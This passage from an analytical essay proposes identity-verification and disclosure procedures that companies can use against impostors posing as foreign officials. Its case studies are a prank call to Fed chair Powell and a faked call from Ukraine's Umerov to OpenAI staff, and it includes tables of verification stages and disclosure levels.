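Even careful staff will sometimes approve an impostor, so a company should decide beforehand how much he could learn. It also needs to decide who checks identities. The Fed's inspector general found that "no single person or group was solely assigned" to verify foreigners who asked to talk to Fed officials. Powell believed this was the international finance division's job, while the division's staff were reassured by Lagarde's conversation. Investigators interviewed eleven employees from three departments and found no violation of policy, perhaps because no policy required anyone to verify the caller.

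One named person, with a deputy for holidays, should be able to block a meeting until the checks are complete. This should not be the person who wants the meeting. At OpenAI, a colleague in security would have had less to gain than Crampton or Baker and could have asked the tedious questions. That colleague could also keep a record of normal meetings with foreign officials, as the Fed's investigators suggested for security monitoring. Powell told them that a one-on-one conversation with someone he didn't know well was extremely unusual for him, so such a record would have made the conversation stand out.

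In a first meeting, staff should say nothing that the company would mind seeing in a newspaper. They can say more as they get better proof of who is listening. The table applies this rule to subjects from the OpenAI call. The levels are suggestions that a company would adjust to its work.

| What the company has confirmed | What staff may discuss | Examples from the call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Published information | Daybreak's announced work for civilian bodies |
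| The official's office requested the meeting | Harmless projects that are not yet public | Ukrainian-language models, medical technology |
| The guest is that official | Plans and contacts he needs for the work | Daybreak Red, the colleague in Washington |
| The guest's identity makes no difference | None of the company's private disagreements or opinions about politicians | Reluctance over offensive AI, Trump's quarrel with Zelensky |

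The rule in the last row matters because genuine officials leak too, and it is the hardest to follow in a friendly conversation. Powell had a similar difficulty when the false Zelensky asked about interest rates. He answered that markets already expected two more quarter-point rises and that the Fed would then consider whether to go further. One person told investigators that this at least looked like confidential information, but Powell disagreed. A written limit would have given him an easy way to decline the question.

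Staff also need permission to end a call with an important guest. Powell noticed that the supposed Zelensky spoke better English than he expected and seemed to be reading from a script. When the caller asked for a money-printing press and a new branch of the Fed in Ukraine, Powell politely said he would get back to him about the branch. GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle* recounts how Senator Ben Cardin did better by ending his call with a fake Dmytro Kuleba. A senator can hang up on a former minister more easily than a policy adviser can hang up on an intelligence chief. The adviser needs a prepared sentence, such as "Our rules require me to ring you back through your embassy", and a boss who won't object to its use.

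Quick reporting limits the damage. The Fed's board complained to its inspector general on 10 February, seventeen days after Powell's conversation and two weeks after his assistant had passed on Yellen's details. An earlier report might have protected her. The Fed gave Powell a rebuilt computer as a precaution, although a preliminary examination had found no sign of hacking. Such precautions are more useful on the first day than in the third week. The NCSC advises employers not to punish people who fall for phishing, because fear of blame makes them slower to report it. This applies even more to a senior employee who has just confided in an impostor for seventeen minutes.

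### The OpenAI meeting under this procedure

The table applies these rules to the OpenAI call. It relies on the pranksters' account of how they arranged the call, and assumes that the company follows its procedure even when everyone is keen to meet.

| Stage | What happened | What the procedure requires | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | A Ukrainian official tells OpenAI that Umerov wants to talk | The named person records the request as unconfirmed and asks the official how Umerov contacted him | Perhaps some doubt |
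| Several weeks of arrangements | No known check | The embassy puts the request to Umerov's office | The office denies it, and the company cancels the meeting |
| Invitation | Crampton sends a Google video invitation | He sends it only to an address that Umerov's office has confirmed | The impostor never receives it |
| Start of the call | The camera stays off, and Zier says she is glad to hear his voice again | The guest reads out the one-time number | He cannot, and the staff hang up |
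| Conversation | The caller asks about offensive AI | Staff keep to what they have confirmed he may hear | A dull recording |
| Afterwards | OpenAI opens an inquiry at an unknown date | Staff report the missing picture the same day | No second call |

The impostor would probably have failed at the second stage, before OpenAI sent him an invitation, because Umerov's real office had never made the request. The Treasury quickly got an answer about the false Zelensky from the Ukrainian embassy, even though Ukraine was at war.

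The biggest danger at this stage was that a diplomat in Washington might have called the San Francisco official who made the introduction and passed on his answer, giving OpenAI official confirmation of a false request. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by naming that official to the embassy as the source of the request and asking the embassy to check with Umerov's office instead.

The same mistake could defeat the one-time number. Suppose, using invented figures, the embassy wrongly confirms one false request in five, and the one-time number stops 19 out of 20 of the remaining impostors. If the two checks fail independently, only one impostor in a hundred gets past both (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). But a diplomat who trusts the man in San Francisco may give him the number to pass on, and he will deliver it to the impostor. In that case the second check adds nothing, and one impostor in five gets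 through. This is why the company should speak to the official's own office at least once.

If both checks had failed, the blank screen would still have given the staff a reason to stop. If they had carried on, the limits on what they could say would have offered little protection, because OpenAI would have believed it had confirmed Umerov's identity. Only the rule about private disagreements would still have applied. It would have barred Crampton from describing his colleagues' reluctance, which was the part of the conversation that pleased the pranksters most.

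### Tact, urgency and foreign introducers

Some officials will dislike being checked. An intelligence chief may take it as an insult, and the person who introduced him may feel that the company doubts his word. The company can reduce offense by applying the same rule to everyone and explaining it before arranging a meeting. It can also point out that the check protects the guest, since impostors damage the reputation of the person whose name they use. Umerov would have had reason to welcome a call from OpenAI, because the pranksters had already used his name in Lithuania and Estonia. Volkov was not offended when the OSCE's Assembly checked with him, and the contact led to an invitation to speak there.

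A few genuine officials may still go to a competitor that asks fewer questions, and losing them will matter to a company that badly wants a government contract. However, any competitor that wins customers this way will also be the easiest for an impostor to reach.

Checks also take a modest amount of time. Suppose a policy team receives ten requests a week from officials it doesn't know, and each takes forty minutes to check. That is less than seven hours of work a week, or about one day for one person. Waiting for replies delays the meetings, but neither OpenAI nor the Fed was dealing with an emergency, and both had at least two weeks.

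If an official calls with an urgent warning, such as that hackers are inside a power company's network, staff can listen before checking who he is, as long as they tell him nothing in return. They can start an internal investigation while a colleague calls the embassy to verify his identity. They should be much slower to take drastic action because of the call, such as cutting off a customer, since an impostor may have called only to give a false warning. Companies can also exchange emergency numbers with the governments they work with, so that staff don't have to search for one at night.

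The company has no authority over a foreign official who makes an introduction. His own government could have made the official in San Francisco check with Kyiv, and could discipline him for failing to, but the company can do neither. It does decide whether to send the invitation, so it can thank him for the introduction, ask how he was contacted, and treat his message as a reason to make its own enquiries first.

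An intelligence chief might want to keep a meeting secret from his embassy. He could then ask his headquarters to confirm his identity to the company, as long as the company finds the headquarters' contact details itself. The company's own government may also be able to help, as the State Department helped Cardin. OpenAI presumably knows whom to ask in Washington.

In its statement to Biddle, OpenAI did not say which of these measures, if any, it has adopted. It could announce that it confirms every foreign official's request through his embassy or ministry, while keeping code phrases and the names of its reviewers secret. An impostor who read the announcement still could not answer the embassy's phone, and genuine officials would know to expect the call.
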